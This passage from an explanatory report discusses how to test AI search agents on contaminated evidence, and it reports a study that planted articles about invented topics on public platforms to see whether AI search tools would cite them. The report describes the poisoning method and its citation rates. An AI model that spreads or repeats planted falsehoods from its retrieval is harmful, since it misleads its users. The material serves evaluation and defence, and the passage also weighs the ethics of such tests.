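Testers should run each agent at several search caps, such as 2, 5, 10 and 50, and plot clean and contaminated accuracy against average cost. A single score that combines accuracy and cost can mislead. In *DeepStress*, AutoRefine, a small agent, had the lowest cost per correct answer with degraded documents but was right only 28% of the time. Rousseau and colleagues also propose a reliability score that gives partial or full credit for not answering when the evidence is bad. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 out of 1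 on it with only 27% correct answers, largely because it ran out of calls and gave no answer.

Whether more searching helps also depends on what later searches return. The false documents in *DeepStress* don't agree with one another, so an agent can look for the answer that recurs. In SearchGEO, a query that is different enough returns unaltered results. An agent would gain less if every query returned the same false claim.

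The comparison also needs a closed-book run. When every document was factually wrong, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are much harder and more recent. Its HotpotQA score mostly reflects parametric knowledge, which the model can use without searching.

### The made-up concept on the live web

In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues published 27 articles on ordinary public platforms about an invented concept, an opinion in a technology debate and an invented product. They then asked ten Chinese and English AI search tools about each topic every day for a week (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Southern reported on 19 October 2026, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that four English-language tools had cited the invented concept, while the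 other topics mostly did not appear.

Each article contained distinctive names, phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They had checked beforehand that these details, or the invented topics, were absent from the tools' answers. The last two columns count responses from the day a tool first cited the articles.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Responses citing them | Responses repeating a planted detail |
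|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages exclude tools that never cited an article on the topic and, for the other tools, the days before they first cited one. Of all 1,004 responses, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. If the responses were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of those on the concept cited an article, compared with 5% for the opinion and 9% for the product.

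The opinion had to compete with many existing pages, so its weak result fits the earlier findings on answer redundancy. But the product was as new to the web as the concept and did little better than the opinion, so novelty alone can't explain the results. The topics also differed in the kind of question asked, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause. In a further test, nine of ten invented topics appeared in at least one tool.

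The study measures exposure and some repetition, but not lost accuracy, because an invented concept has no correct answer that the tools could have given beforehand. A response that cited an article to question it would also still count as a citation. The result shows that new public text can reach these tools within days, but not that the same text would make them answer wrongly about a well-documented fact.

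Raw citation counts are also hard to compare because some tools cite many more pages than others. In an earlier survey of 120 questions, Liu and colleagues found that Grok cited an average of 52 pages per question and Qwen 6.5. A tester should report both the number and the share of citations that are false.

### Limits on placing false text on the live web

False text on the live web can mislead people who never agreed to take part in a test, and the tester can't fully withdraw it. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after the eleventh day of measurements, but some tools kept citing them until the experiment ended four days later. Deleting a page therefore doesn't immediately restore the clean condition.

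Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and content aimed at vulnerable people. They did not impersonate anyone, added a research label to the posts they could still edit, checked for leftover traces and informed all ten providers. In a separate test, however, they paid a marketing service to publish posts about an invented research topic. They did not control these posts and could only ask the service and the platforms to remove them.

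These precautions also limit what a live test can measure. To measure lost accuracy, a tester needs questions with true answers, and planting false answers to them on the live web would mean publishing falsehoods about real subjects. Testers should run that kind of test on a frozen corpus or recorded results, as Chen and colleagues did.

Observation is the safer choice on the live web. *SafeSearch* (2025) used observation to show that search agents already encounter low-quality results, which can misguide them. *GEO-Flag* (2026) develops detectors for pages written to attract AI search tools, although such pages may be accurate. To test an agent on real falsehoods, a tester can save existing misleading pages, check them against reliable sources, and insert the copies into recorded search results that only that agent can see.
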